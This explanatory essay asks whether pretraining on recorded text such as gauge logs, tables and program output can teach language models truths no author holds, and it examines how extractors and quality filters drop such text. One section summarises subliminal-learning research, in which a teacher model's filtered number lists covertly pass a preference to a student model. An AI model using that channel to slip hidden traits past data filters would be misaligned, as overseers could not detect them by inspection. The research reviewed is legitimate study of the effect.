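# Tables, logs, measurements and program outputs in language-model training: can they teach truths no author holds?

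## Text fixed by the world and text fixed by belief

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It writes text by estimating which words are likely to come next. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers run a very large body of text through the network and adjust the parameters so that it predicts that text better. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report that the largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, was pretrained on 2 trillion pieces of text. Later stages use human ratings or automatic checks of answers.

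Most of the text language models train on comes from people saying what they thought, or what they wanted others to think. Some of it comes from weather station logs, laboratory tables of measurements, move-by-move records of chess games, and program output, where nobody's opinion determined what came next. The question here is whether a model trained only to predict text can learn truths that none of the writers knew, and whether it can learn them only from this second kind of text.

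### Next-token prediction and log loss

The network predicts tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word, a symbol or a group of digits. GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", as Millière and Buckner report, and GPT-3 treats 940 as one token but splits 941 into "9" and "41". They link this quirk to the trouble that language models have with long arithmetic, which could also hinder learning from columns of numbers. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as simply a rule that turns any stretch of text into probabilities for the next token. The expression $p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$ is the probability that the network gives to token number $i$ after the earlier ones.

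Training compares that distribution with the token that did come next and computes a penalty, the log loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$$

The loss is measured in bits because the logarithm has base 2. If the network gave the true next token a probability of one half, the loss is 1 bit, and at one quarter it is 2 bits. At 99% it is 0.014 bits, and at 1% it is 6.64 bits, so confident mistakes produce large losses. Losses add up along a document, and training adjusts the parameters to lower the average.

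*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had a perplexity of about 12.5 on text from outside its training set. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average loss in bits, so that is roughly 3.6 bits per token. In the same study, 60 people guessed the next token of web text correctly 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was correct 56% of the time. People write this kind of text easily but predict it badly, and the loss formula doesn't limit a predictor to the ability of whoever wrote the text.

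What probability should a network give when the same words have different continuations on different pages? Say that a fraction $q$ of pages continue a phrase with "never" and the rest with "sometimes", and that the network gives "never" the probability $p$. Its average loss on that word is

$$-q\log_2 p-(1-q)\log_2(1-p).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p=q$, so the network does best by matching the frequency of each continuation in the text, whether or not the continuation is true.

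### What the pages reward and what the log rewards

In an invented example, a thousand web pages (travel guides, blog posts, a school's geography notes) say that a river never freezes in March, and their authors believe it. An automatic gauge on the bank has logged one line for each of 30 Marches, and 9 of those lines show ice. The log is on a public server and ends up in a training corpus, though nobody has ever read it.

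The pages are asserted text, because their tokens depend on what an author believes or wants to say. The log is recorded text, because an instrument, process, rule or machine fixed its tokens regardless of what anyone believed. If all thousand authors changed their minds, the log would not change. Recorded text can still be wrong, as when a gauge with a broken sensor logs ice in July, and asserted text is often right.

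Suppose that each of a thousand pages contains the words "In March the river never freezes". A network that gives "never" a probability of 99% has a total loss of 14.5 bits on that word across all the pages. A network that correctly gives "sometimes" 99% and "never" 1% has a loss of 6,644 bits on the same pages, so training would push it strongly toward the false claim.

Training also rewards a network for working out who is writing. Suppose instead that 900 pages falsely say the river "never" freezes and 100 pages, all by hydrologists, say "sometimes". A network that cannot tell the authors apart does best by giving "never" a probability of 90%, and its average loss on the word is then 0.47 bits. But hydrologists write about discharge and stage heights, and a network that picks up on this can bring the loss close to zero, a reduction of almost half a bit per page. Once the network has the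 author's opinion, information about whether the river freezes would not reduce the loss further, because the state of the river makes no additional difference to the next word.

Andreas tried this on a small dataset he calls an incoherent encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, a third believe a different set B, and a third believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without author labels, and trained a small network of an older type to predict them. He then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activations, and it recovered the author's type from the fifth token with 98% accuracy on new articles. When he started the network from the average internal state for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. The experiment doesn't need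 to specify whether A or B is true, because the answer would not change any token or loss. Andreas says real models infer authors much less cleanly.

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call such errors imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers with high likelihood on the training text. They wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models within a family generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a dull but true answer about glass and reflection, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

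Lin and colleagues contrast this with a different kind of error. GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123, but the correct answer is 152,643. A rule fixes the digits of a product, so correct worked multiplications are recorded text. A model that predicts such text better makes fewer mistakes of this kind, whereas one that predicts superstitions better repeats more of them. I'd discount the 58% somewhat, or at least not read it as an error rate for ordinary questions, because for a little over half the set, the team had removed every question that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. The models also date from 2021 or earlier (GPT-3 is from 2020), and developers now do much more training after the imitation stage.

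Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, ran a more controlled version. He trained small networks from scratch on mathematical problems, each appearing once with the correct answer and once with a wrong answer produced by a single consistent false rule. The correct answer received 44% to 49% of the probability, depending on network size, whereas matching the frequencies exactly would give 50%. He attributes the shortfall to the length of the answers. When false answers made up 60% of the corpus, the network gave the false answer the higher probability in 72% of pairs, and at 80%, in 90% of pairs. He concludes that, within these settings, the training objective has no built-in "truth compass". The correct answer did gain an advantage over one false rule of a different construction, and he could not work out why. His largest networks, at about 3 billion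 parameters, are also far smaller than commercial models.

The same loss gives a different result on the gauge log. Each line ends in "ice" or "open water", and by the frequency rule the best constant probability for "ice" is 9 in 30, or 30%, whatever the pages' writers think. But this pressure acts on the log's tokens. The same network can give "never" 99% in a travel guide and "ice" 30% in the log without any penalty for the inconsistency, because the contexts differ.

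### Three kinds of truth

| Kind of truth | Example from the river | Does it count as a truth no author holds? |
|---|---|---|
| Held by some author | A ferry crosses the river, as many of the page authors know | No |
| Recorded but read by nobody | The river had ice in 9 particular Marches, each with its own line in the log | Yes |
| Never recorded but inferable from records | The chance of ice in any given March is somewhere around 30% | Yes |

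A truth no author holds is a true proposition that no author in the corpus believed when writing, whether or not anyone or anything recorded data bearing on it. If a single hydrologist posts a page saying that the river freezes in some Marches, that proposition no longer qualifies, even if a thousand pages contradict it. A model that then gets the river right has picked out a well-informed minority view, which is a useful ability but different from learning a truth no author holds. An angler who has stood on the ice but never written about it does not disqualify the proposition, because he is not an author in the corpus.

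A network learns the two kinds that count in different ways. It can memorize a line of the log, but it has to infer the chance of ice, which appears on no line. The chance of ice is a hidden variable, a quantity that nobody records but that affects the gauge's readings. Some truths fall outside the table altogether. For example, if no evidence survives of whether the river froze in March 1340, no amount of text can teach a network whether it did.

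### The question and its two answers

The question, then, is whether recorded text is the only part of pretraining that pushes a model toward truths no author holds.

One answer is yes. Andreas describes the production of text in three steps: draw an agent with certain beliefs and desires, let the agent form an intention to communicate, and let the intention produce an utterance. The river is not part of any step and can affect the text only through somebody's beliefs, so a network with a perfect model of those beliefs gains nothing by also modeling the river. Andreas adds in a footnote that this is a simplification, and that real corpora also contain text from automated processes with no intention behind them. The gauge log is text of this kind, and on this view so is every token that could teach a model something the text's authors did not know.

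The other answer is that asserted text carries such a signal too, because beliefs have causes. Suppose that in certain years a baker inland complains about late flour, a builder downstream complains about late timber, and a school reports that it called off a boat trip. None of them knows that the river froze. A network that treats ice as the common cause could predict all three reports, and the fact that they appear in the same years, at a lower loss than a network that handles each report separately. Training on assertions alone could therefore teach a network a truth that no author held.

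*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) builds a training method on this idea. It separates "agent A asserts x" from "x is true", and addresses the worry that most training data outside mathematics and formal science consists of assertions. Whenever someone asserts x, the system must include "x is true" among the hidden variables that might explain the assertion, and so must assign a probability to x itself. LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing the design under the name Scientist AI. The method is a proposed change to training, so it is weak evidence about ordinary pretraining, which has no such rule. The system also uses records. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, it looks for the facts that best explain both what people said and a stock of verified facts.

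Krestnikov's result gives the second answer some support. When the wrong answers in his corpus were random rather than produced by one rule, a network of 86 million parameters gave the correct answer 59.0% of the probability, compared with the 50% that frequency matching predicts. Training seems to favor the truth somewhat when errors are scattered. But half of the solutions in his corpus already contained the correct answers, so the experiment concerns truths that some author holds.

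The thousand unanimous pages are the hard case. They could agree because the river never freezes or because everyone copied the same mistaken guidebook. If the rest of the corpus fits both explanations equally well, the training loss cannot favor either one. The log can distinguish them if the network connects the river in the log with the river in the guides, and so could enough complaints about late flour. Much of the disagreement between the two answers is about how often ordinary assertions contain such indirect evidence from people who did not share the mistake.

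It matters whether records are the only text that can teach a model truths no author holds, because some people want to learn things from models that nobody already knows. Developers can reward true answers only about things they can observe, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that a model trained this way may still behave dishonestly elsewhere. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) concerns a further problem, whether a model represents beliefs of its own at all. If records are the only source, pretraining can take a model beyond human knowledge only in fields where instruments, rules or machines produced text, and a developer could list those fields by going through the corpus.

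## Sorting a corpus: which tokens come from the world

A developer who wants to list those fields has to sort tokens rather than documents, because one sentence in a medical journal can contain a measurement, a calculation and an opinion.

### The two-way test

To classify a token, we can imagine changing the fact it is about while the author's beliefs stay the same, then changing the beliefs while the fact stays the same. The token is recorded if only the first change would alter it, and asserted if only the second would. By this test, the gauge log's "ice" is recorded and the travel guide's "never" is asserted. Some tokens respond to both changes, and some respond to neither, such as the comma between two readings.

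The test holds the text before the token fixed, because the network already has that text when it predicts the token. "Beliefs" here means what the author thinks about the matter, apart from what a display shows. A nurse who copies 38.4 from a thermometer believes that the display reads 38.4, but she would have written the same number if she had expected 37. Her token therefore counts as recorded, but it isn't a truth no author holds, because she knows it. Records that people copy by hand can supply such truths only through patterns that no copyist noticed across the entries.

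Scientists have sometimes made these changes in real experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) describes a dispute between the laboratories of Ernest Rutherford and Hans Pettersson over whether certain elements, including silicon, give off charged particles under radioactive bombardment. Observers watched a screen for faint flashes. Pettersson's assistants reported flashes from silicon, but Rutherford's did not. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited Pettersson's laboratory and had the assistants watch the screen while he secretly switched between normal conditions and an arrangement in which no particle could reach the screen. They reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both. The counts in those notebooks were therefore asserted text, even though they were numbers, because they barely changed when the fact changed and the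 assistants' beliefs did not.

The chemists Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier provide the opposite case. Priestley taught Lavoisier to test a gas by running it into a graduated tube over water, adding nitric oxide and noting how far the water level moved. Priestley thought the change measured phlogiston, a substance he believed burning things released. Lavoisier came to think it measured oxygen, yet he went on reporting the same levels as Priestley. The readings did not depend on which theory the chemist held, but the word "phlogiston" written next to them did.

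Drawings and eyewitness reports often fall between the two. In 1875 Arthur Worthington drew the splashes of falling milk drops from memory, and his drawings were symmetrical. When he switched to photography in 1894, the splashes turned out to be irregular, and he found that he had drawn some lopsided splashes years earlier but dismissed them as accidents. His drawings depended on both the drops and his idea of a proper splash.

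### Three specimens

The first specimen is an invented results sentence from a drug trial:

> Depression scores fell by 9.1 points on the drug and 7.4 on placebo, t(198) = 2.10, p = .037, a clinically meaningful benefit.

The numbers 9.1 and 7.4 change if patients respond differently. Depression scores come from interviews or questionnaires, so people's hopes can also change them, but those hopes cannot favor one group if neither the patients nor the raters know who took the drug. t(198) = 2.10 gives the gap between the groups relative to the scatter among 200 patients, and p is the probability of a gap at least that large if the drug did nothing. A formula gives .037 from 198 and 2.10, so a network could in principle calculate it. The words "clinically meaningful" depend on the author's opinion of how much a gap of 1.7 points matters. The first word of the sentence also depends on opinion,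 because somebody decided to measure depression scores rather than, say, days off work.

The second specimen is a short chess game in the usual notation:

```
1. e4 e5 2. Bc4 Nc6 3. Qh5 Nf6 4. Qxf7# 1-0
```

The players chose the moves, so those tokens depend on what each player believed about the position. Black played Nf6, which attacks the white queen, and evidently did not see the threat of checkmate. But the rules limit every choice (White has 20 legal first moves), and some tokens involve no choice at all. The "x" is there because the queen captured a pawn, the "#" because the position is checkmate, and the "1-0" because checkmate wins. Black's opinion of Nf6 doesn't affect the "#", so a network trained on game files could learn something about the rules from it. Serious games often end when one player resigns, and then the "1-0" depends on the loser's belief that the position was hopeless.

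The third specimen is a terminal session, in which a user types commands after each dollar sign and the machine prints the results:

```
$ cat notes.txt
The river never freezes in March.
$ grep -c ice gauge.log
9
```

The user chose the commands based on what they wanted to know. The `cat` command prints the contents of a file, and this file contains somebody's opinion, so a belief determined the words even though a machine printed them. The `grep -c` command counts the lines that contain a given word, and the 9 depends only on the gauge log, even if the user expected 0. Program output is unusual because the person who typed the command often doesn't know the next token, whereas the author of the trial sentence knew the numbers before writing it. The tests on code address the empirical question of what models learn from such output.

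### Kinds of record

The same exercise works for whole families of text, though each family lets belief in somewhere.

| Kind of record | What fixes its tokens | Where belief can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument readings | The instrument's response to its surroundings | Placement, calibration, which readings people keep |
| Experimental results | What happened in the experiment | Choice of outcome, dropped runs, publication |
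| Sports scores and game results | Play, under rules | Refereeing, resignations |
| Official statistics | Counts of registered events or survey answers | Definitions, willingness to report |
| Execution traces (line-by-line records of a program's run) | The program, its input and the machine | Choice of program and input |
| Biological sequences | The molecule, as a sequencing machine reads it | Choice of species, labels for what a sequence does |

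Execution traces come closest to pure recorded text, since anyone can rerun the program and get the same tokens if it uses no random numbers or outside data. Official statistics are the most mixed. An unemployment rate changes when people lose jobs, and also when a government redefines who counts as looking for work. In a sequence database, the letters of a protein are recorded, but the description of its function may be a biologist's guess based on a similar protein.

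### How belief gets into records

Choosing what to measure is the mildest route. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, imagined Galileo and an Aristotelian physicist watching the same pendulum. The Aristotelian would record the stone's weight, its starting height and the time it took to come to rest. Galileo would record the pendulum's length, the angle and the time per swing. Neither record would be false, but no one could learn from the Aristotelian's how the time per swing depends on the length.

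Dropping readings does more damage. In April 1912, while measuring the electron's charge, Robert Millikan wrote "Publish" beside his data for one oil drop. He then calculated the charge, found that it disagreed with his other values, wrote "Won't work" and never published the data.

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of this kind of selection. Drug companies must report all their mid- and late-stage trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to get a drug approved, so the agency's reviews include trials that journals never published. The team compared these reviews with the journal articles for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, with 13,747 patients, and then compared the results with those from 74 trials of older drugs. The FDA judged 15 of the newer trials positive,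 and journals reported all 15 as positive. Of the other 15, seven were reported accurately, six were never published, and two appeared only in one pooled article, which had a positive headline result and did not disclose until the fifth page of its results section that the individual trials had failed. Among the older drugs, 4 of 37 negative trials were reported accurately.

The distortion is visible in the effect size, which is the drug's advantage over placebo measured in standard deviations. For the older drugs it was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. For the newer ones it was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the files, and the gap vanished when the team counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. So the bias has probably shrunk, at least for this class of drug.

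The two-way test can miss selection, because every published number can pass it. If the patients had responded differently, the number in the article would have changed, whatever the company hoped, but the company's hopes affect which articles exist. A network trained only on the journals would best predict results for the older drugs by expecting effects of around 0.41. It would seem to have inferred the drugs' actual advantage, which is closer to 0.31. The FDA's reviews are public, and if the corpus includes them too, a network could detect that the two sources disagree.

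Misreporting changes the tokens themselves. For *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) built statcheck, a program that extracts each test statistic and its degrees of freedom (the 198 in the trial sentence), recalculates p from them and compares the result with the printed value. They ran it on 30,717 articles from eight journals, and it found 258,105 p-values in 16,695 of them. In 49.6% of those 16,695 articles, at least one printed p-value did not match the recalculated value. In 12.9%, at least one error moved a result across .05, the usual threshold for calling a result significant.

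Counted by p-value, the error rates are lower, with 9.7% inconsistent and 1.4% grossly inconsistent. Statcheck also makes mistakes. In a check against 49 articles that people had gone through by hand, it extracted about two thirds of the results and flagged 7.2% of them, compared with 4.3% for the human checkers. It ignores corrections for multiple tests, and it counts "p = .000" as an error because a p-value cannot be exactly zero. It does allow for rounding. With 28 degrees of freedom, a t of 2.0 gives p = .055, which conflicts with a printed "p < .05", but statcheck accepts the result because the unrounded t could have been 2.05, which gives p = .0498.

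Gross errors were more common among p-values reported as significant (1.56%) than among those reported as nonsignificant (0.97%), so they may reflect authors' beliefs as well as typing mistakes. Nuijten and colleagues can't say why the rates differ. Authors may round down on purpose, as 20% of psychologists admitted doing in a survey the paper cites, or check welcome results less carefully, or journals may prefer papers whose errors happen to make results significant. In each case, training a network to predict these articles rewards it for learning the formula, which matches the printed value about nine times in ten, and slightly rewards it for learning the bias toward significance.

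Coding categories can hide a result even when every number is accurate. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes antidepressant trials that recorded suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts as "emotional lability", treatment failure or dropping out. A fabricated result fails the test because it would be the same whatever happened to the patients. Statcheck would catch a forger whose p value doesn't match the t value, but not one who invents a t value and calculates p from it.

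### Whether any observation is free of theory

Some philosophers would object to sorting tokens this way. Norwood Hanson argued in 1958 that seeing is "theory-laden", meaning that what people observe depends on what they already think. Kuhn made the argument famous four years later, citing an experiment in which people who glimpsed a black four of hearts reported an ordinary red one. The argument also applies to instruments. A thermometer reading supports a claim about a patient's temperature only if certain theoretical claims about thermometers hold, whether or not the nurse has ever thought about them. If belief shapes every observation, nothing seems to belong in the recorded column of the two-way test.

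One reply is that the theory behind an observation need not be the theory under test. Kosso (1998), in *Observation*, suggests that this independence can break the circle. A doctor relies on the physics of thermometers to find out whether a patient has a fever, but that physics doesn't depend on whether the patient has one. Another reply is that an assumption can shape how a result is described without determining the result. Millikan assumed that electric charge comes in equal units and described his measurements in those terms. But the philosopher James Woodward points out that the experiment could still have shown that charge does not come in units. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of science have given up on observation without theory and see little harm in theory that is correct.

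These replies save the test if its scope is modest. Theory fixes the questions, the units and the column headings, and those tokens count as asserted. Given the heading "water level, in inches", the number underneath can still depend on the water. The test is harder to apply when extracting the number relies heavily on theory. Physicists estimate the masses of colliding black holes from gravitational waves with models built on general relativity, and they have few independent ways to check the theory in such extreme conditions. One check is to subtract the modeled signal and test whether the remainder looks like noise. A table of black-hole masses is recorded text in a weaker sense than a table of water levels, because a different theory would have produced different numbers from the same signal.

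### What a reading is about

Heat expands the mercury in a thermometer, and people convert the height of the column into degrees. A reading is therefore first a fact about the instrument, and is a fact about the patient or the river only if the instrument works as people assume. When Bernard Katz recorded the electrical activity of nerves, his numbers depended on the nerve, but also on the quirks of his galvanometers, the position of the electrodes, and the vibration when his teacher, A. V. Hill, walked up and down the stairs outside.

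It helps to write a reading $r$ as

$$r = \theta + b + \varepsilon,$$

where $\theta$ is the true value, $b$ is a constant error (or bias) in the instrument, and $\varepsilon$ is noise that varies from reading to reading. The noise averages out over many readings. The bias does not. If the river gauge's thermometer reads 2 degrees too high, a network that predicts the log best predicts the inflated readings, and no number of further lines from that thermometer can separate $\theta$ from $b$. A second thermometer with an unknown bias of its own would reveal only the difference between the two biases.

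To detect an error in the thermometer, the network would need an independent reference. Suppose a separate sensor logs ice, and ice keeps appearing when the thermometer reads 2°C. Fresh water freezes at 0°C, so the thermometer probably reads 2 degrees too high. A network that connected the two columns could in principle represent this error even if no technician had noticed it. That would be a truth no author holds, though it would be about the thermometer rather than the river.

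Calling a reading an error assumes that the river has a temperature for the thermometer to get wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* calls this the realist view and contrasts it with operationalism, on which the measuring procedure helps fix what "temperature" means. An operationalist can still say that the thermometer disagrees with others. On either view, the evidence available to a network that has only text is disagreement among records.

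### Numbers that a language model wrote

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for thirty sample lines of river gauge data and posts them online, where a crawler collects them for the next training corpus. The lines have dates, decimals and the right column headings, but they would be the same even if the river had frozen every March, so they are not records of the river. Scientists also use invented data, often to test their software, because they know exactly what they put in, but it becomes a problem when it is no longer labeled as invented.

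The lines would change if the chatbot changed, so they do record the model that wrote them. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that such a record can carry unexpected information, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A "teacher" model is told to love cats and then asked to continue a list of random numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything but numbers and separators. A "student" model, which never receives the instruction, trains on the remaining answers. When asked for its favorite animal, the student is then more likely to say cats.

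Nief and colleagues repeated this with open models. In their best setting with the standard instructions, a student built on Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. The rate fell to 12.9% when they removed a line of standard instructions that had been present during training. The effect also depended on the size of the small add-on they trained in place of the full network (LoRA), and it disappeared when they trained the full network. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

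Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, did find the effect in Llama 3.1, using 30,000 number lists per animal. In some cases the student's preference for the target animal rose to almost 100%. They tested whether the numbers carried meaning, as they would if a cat-loving teacher's lists had extra nines because cats have nine lives. They added random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared, which should blur any meaningful association, but the effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in Google's Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. They conclude that the signal comes largely from accidental quirks of the teacher's weights, which is why a reader who inspects the numbers finds nothing.

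Contrary to that account, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a student does not strictly need the same quirks as its teacher. Preferences passed between models with different starting weights, training text and architectures. They also passed when the team trained the full network, which contradicts Nief and colleagues. But transfer between different models was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training text both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

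Tang and colleagues also tested which feature of the numbers carries the preference. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then took lists from an unbiased model and replaced every number with a random draw at those frequencies. This removed any order or connection to the prompt but still preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in small Pythia models, though only 5% to 36% in OLMo, another open model family. Earlier experiments on larger chat models had found that shuffling the numbers mostly removed the effect, so the feature that carries the preference seems to vary by model.

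Most of this work concerns small models and favorite animals, and the students trained on concentrated data from one teacher, which a web-sized corpus would dilute. It still rules out sorting by appearance, because a filter that keeps text with many digits and few adjectives would have kept every one of these lists. A log that dates from before language models could write one avoids this problem, but a newer log needs some evidence of its origin, such as a match with the station's own archive or, for program output, a rerun that gives the same result.

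## Measuring how much recorded text reaches a model

Nobody can apply the two-way test by hand to hundreds of billions of tokens, so an estimate of the recorded share of a corpus has to come from samples. One workable procedure is to sort the pages by format, read a few hundred from each format, and note what fraction of their tokens the test would count as recorded. If format $f$ makes up a share $s_f$ of the corpus, and a fraction $r_f$ of its tokens are recorded, then the recorded share of the whole corpus is

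$$R = \sum_f s_f\, r_f.$$

Developers also add sources from outside the web crawl, mainly code, which must be counted separately. The estimate must then allow for what software deleted earlier. A program extracts the words from each web page, then rules discard low-quality pages, and both steps tend to remove tables and logs.

### Counting pages by format

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) built WebOrganizer, which sorts such pages by topic and by format, with 24 categories of each. They described each category, had large language models label about a million sample pages, and trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce their labels. The classifier then labeled a corpus of 200 billion tokens. By format, personal blogs made up 22.9% of the corpus, product pages 11.5%, news articles 9.0%,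 and "Structured Data" 2.1%, or about 4.2 billion tokens.

That 2.1% is neither an upper nor a lower bound on recorded text. The category covers pages with "multiple data entries with a common structure", and its examples include glossaries and dictionaries as well as tables and data files. A glossary is asserted rather than recorded text. The classifier also labels each page only by its most prominent format, so a journal article with forty measured values goes under Academic Writing, a match report under News Article, and a software manual that includes program output under Documentation.

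The labels also contain errors. On pages whose format the large model was confident about, the small classifier agreed with it 91.8% of the time overall and 80.5% of the time in the worst category. An 8% error rate is large compared with a category that makes up 2% of the total, although pages wrongly included in the category and pages wrongly left out may partly cancel.

The table below combines shares from Wettig and colleagues with recorded fractions that are only guesses, to show how the formula behaves.

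| Format | Share of corpus | Guessed recorded fraction | Contribution to $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured Data | 2.1% | 50% | 1.05 points |
| Academic Writing | 2.7% | 10% | 0.27 points |
| News Article | 9.0% | 3% | 0.27 points |
| Documentation | 0.6% | 10% | 0.06 points |
| The other 20 formats | 85.6% | 1% | 0.86 points |
| Whole corpus | 100% | | about 2.5% |

If the guess for the other 20 formats rises from 1% to 3%, the total rises to 4.2%. Anyone making a careful estimate should therefore spend most of the reading time on blogs and product pages, where recorded tokens are sparse but there is a great deal of text.

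Wettig and colleagues started with 1.64 trillion tokens, and standard filtering rules and the removal of duplicates left 200 billion. Because 88% of the text was removed before they counted, the 2.1% can't show how much structured data was lost. They then tried two filters that score pages for quality. A filter for educational value raised the share of Structured Data to 2.8%, and a filter for text resembling a reference collection, made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations, lowered it to 1.8%. Neither figure shows whether the remaining pages were data files or dictionaries.

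### What extraction does to tables

A web page arrives as HTML, the markup code that browsers turn into a layout. An extractor converts this to plain text and is meant to leave out menus and advertisements. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compared three widely used extractors.

jusText cuts a page into blocks and keeps those that look like running prose, judging by their length, how many links they have, and how many stop words they contain (very common words such as "the" and "of"). A table of readings has almost no stop words, and jusText generally removes tables altogether. Trafilatura tries to rebuild them with vertical bars between the columns, but it can lose what was in the cells. Resiliparse writes out the cells with spaces between them and sometimes runs them together. On a page from a Pokémon encyclopedia, an attack with a power of 80 and an accuracy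 of 90% comes out of resiliparse as "08080 09090%". Trafilatura loses most of the rows from the same page. The river gauge's readings could reach a model in either state, and a garbled number still looks like a number.

Developers have usually run one extractor on everything. FineWeb and RefinedWeb, two of the best-known open datasets, use trafilatura, while DCLM uses resiliparse and Nemotron-CC uses jusText. The choice of extractor can therefore determine whether a model sees most web tables.

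To measure the effect, Li and colleagues built a set of table-rich pages called CC-Tables. They kept pages with a table that had headers, enough rows and columns, and the same number of columns in each row. They then trained a classifier to pick out useful tables, with Wikipedia and government sites as good examples and product lists, website traffic statistics and AccuWeather forecasts among the bad ones. Traffic statistics are recorded text, so even a dataset designed to recover tables deliberately leaves out some records. Resiliparse extracted 62 billion tokens from the same pages, trafilatura 59 billion and jusText 21 billion. These totals include the prose around the tables.

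The team trained 7-billion-parameter models on a mix of 80% ordinary web text and 20% CC-Tables, and tested them on WikiTableQuestions, which supplies a table with each question about it. The score measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one.

| Table pages in the training mix | Training tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 276 billion | 1.1 |
| 20%, through resiliparse | 138 billion | 11.9 |
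| 20%, through trafilatura | 138 billion | 3.7 |
| 20%, through jusText | 138 billion | 1.6 |

The model without table pages had twice as much training as the others, so the comparison probably understates what the table pages added. The test used 100 questions, each in seven table layouts, and the team could not fully assess how much scores vary between training runs at this size. The half-point gap between jusText and no table pages therefore means little. Resiliparse's lead over trafilatura looks solid, since it also appeared when table pages made up 10% of the mix (10.1 against 2.2) and 50% (12.4 against 3.4). Li and colleagues can't say how much of that lead comes from formatting and how much from lost cells or differences in the surrounding text.

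All four scores are low, but the same pattern appeared in DCLM-7B-8k, a model trained on 2.8 trillion tokens. It nearly matched Meta's Llama 3 8B on a set of general language tests (56.0 against 56.5) but scored 5.0 on the table questions, where Llama scored 29.3. Redoing the last stretch of its training with 20% table pages raised its table score to 22.7 and lowered its general score to 53.7. WikiTableQuestions measures whether a model can read a table in its prompt, not whether the tables in its training text taught it anything about rivers or patients, though a model that cannot read a table is unlikely to have learned much from one.

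Extractors also mishandle program output, because web pages usually show it in the same kind of block as code. jusText often leaves these blocks out. Trafilatura keeps some but collapses the line breaks and indentation, so a command and its result can end up on one line.

### Rules that reject numeric pages

After extraction, most pipelines apply simple numerical rules to remove spam, menus and broken pages. The company preprint *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) lists every threshold in its pipeline. Many of the rules go back to DeepMind's Gopher model, and other pipelines use similar ones.

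The invented river gauge log shows how such rules affect a record. Suppose each of its 30 lines gives a date and the river's state, such as "1994-03 ice" or "1995-03 open water", and 9 of the lines record ice. The log then has 81 words and 506 characters, counting line breaks.

| Rule in FLUX | Limit | The gauge log |
|---|---|---|
| Words that contain letters | at least 80% | 63% |
| Stop words | at least 20% | 0% |
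| Digits, as a share of characters | at most 15% | 36% |
| Characters in the most common two-word phrase | at most 20% | 42% |

The log breaks all four rules, and breaking one would be enough to discard it. The rules can't separate accurate instrument records from junk text, since both lack the ordinary mixture of words that the rules require.

Records inside longer pages are subject to different rules, which delete single lines. FLUX deletes any line with fewer than two words and any line that contains only a date or time. If the terminal session from the earlier specimens appeared in a long tutorial, FLUX would delete the log count, 9, and keep "The river never freezes in March." On one medical journal page, resiliparse put table entries on separate lines, so a rule like this would delete every entry that is a single number. If these deletions remove more than 5% of a page's words, FLUX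 rejects the whole page.

Gowtham and colleagues counted what each rule removed from 10,000 Common Crawl files, which held 424.9 billion tokens. A language check sent 81% of those tokens to a separate multilingual pile. A page of bare numbers contains little language to identify, so some numeric pages may have been removed at this point, before any quality rule was applied. The rule about words with letters then removed 2.36 million pages and 2.25 billion tokens, and the 20% stop-word rule removed 6.6 million pages and 3.5 billion tokens. Together, these two rules removed about 7% of the tokens that had passed the language check.

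Those counts include every page that failed, such as keyword spam and lists of names, so they overstate the number of numeric pages by an unknown amount. The repetition rules removed much more, 19.4 billion tokens, and some of that was probably logs, which are naturally repetitive. No removals are listed for the digit rule, perhaps because other rules had already caught the same pages. The figures are also rough, since the listed removals would leave about 47 billion tokens but the stated final total is 37.6 billion.

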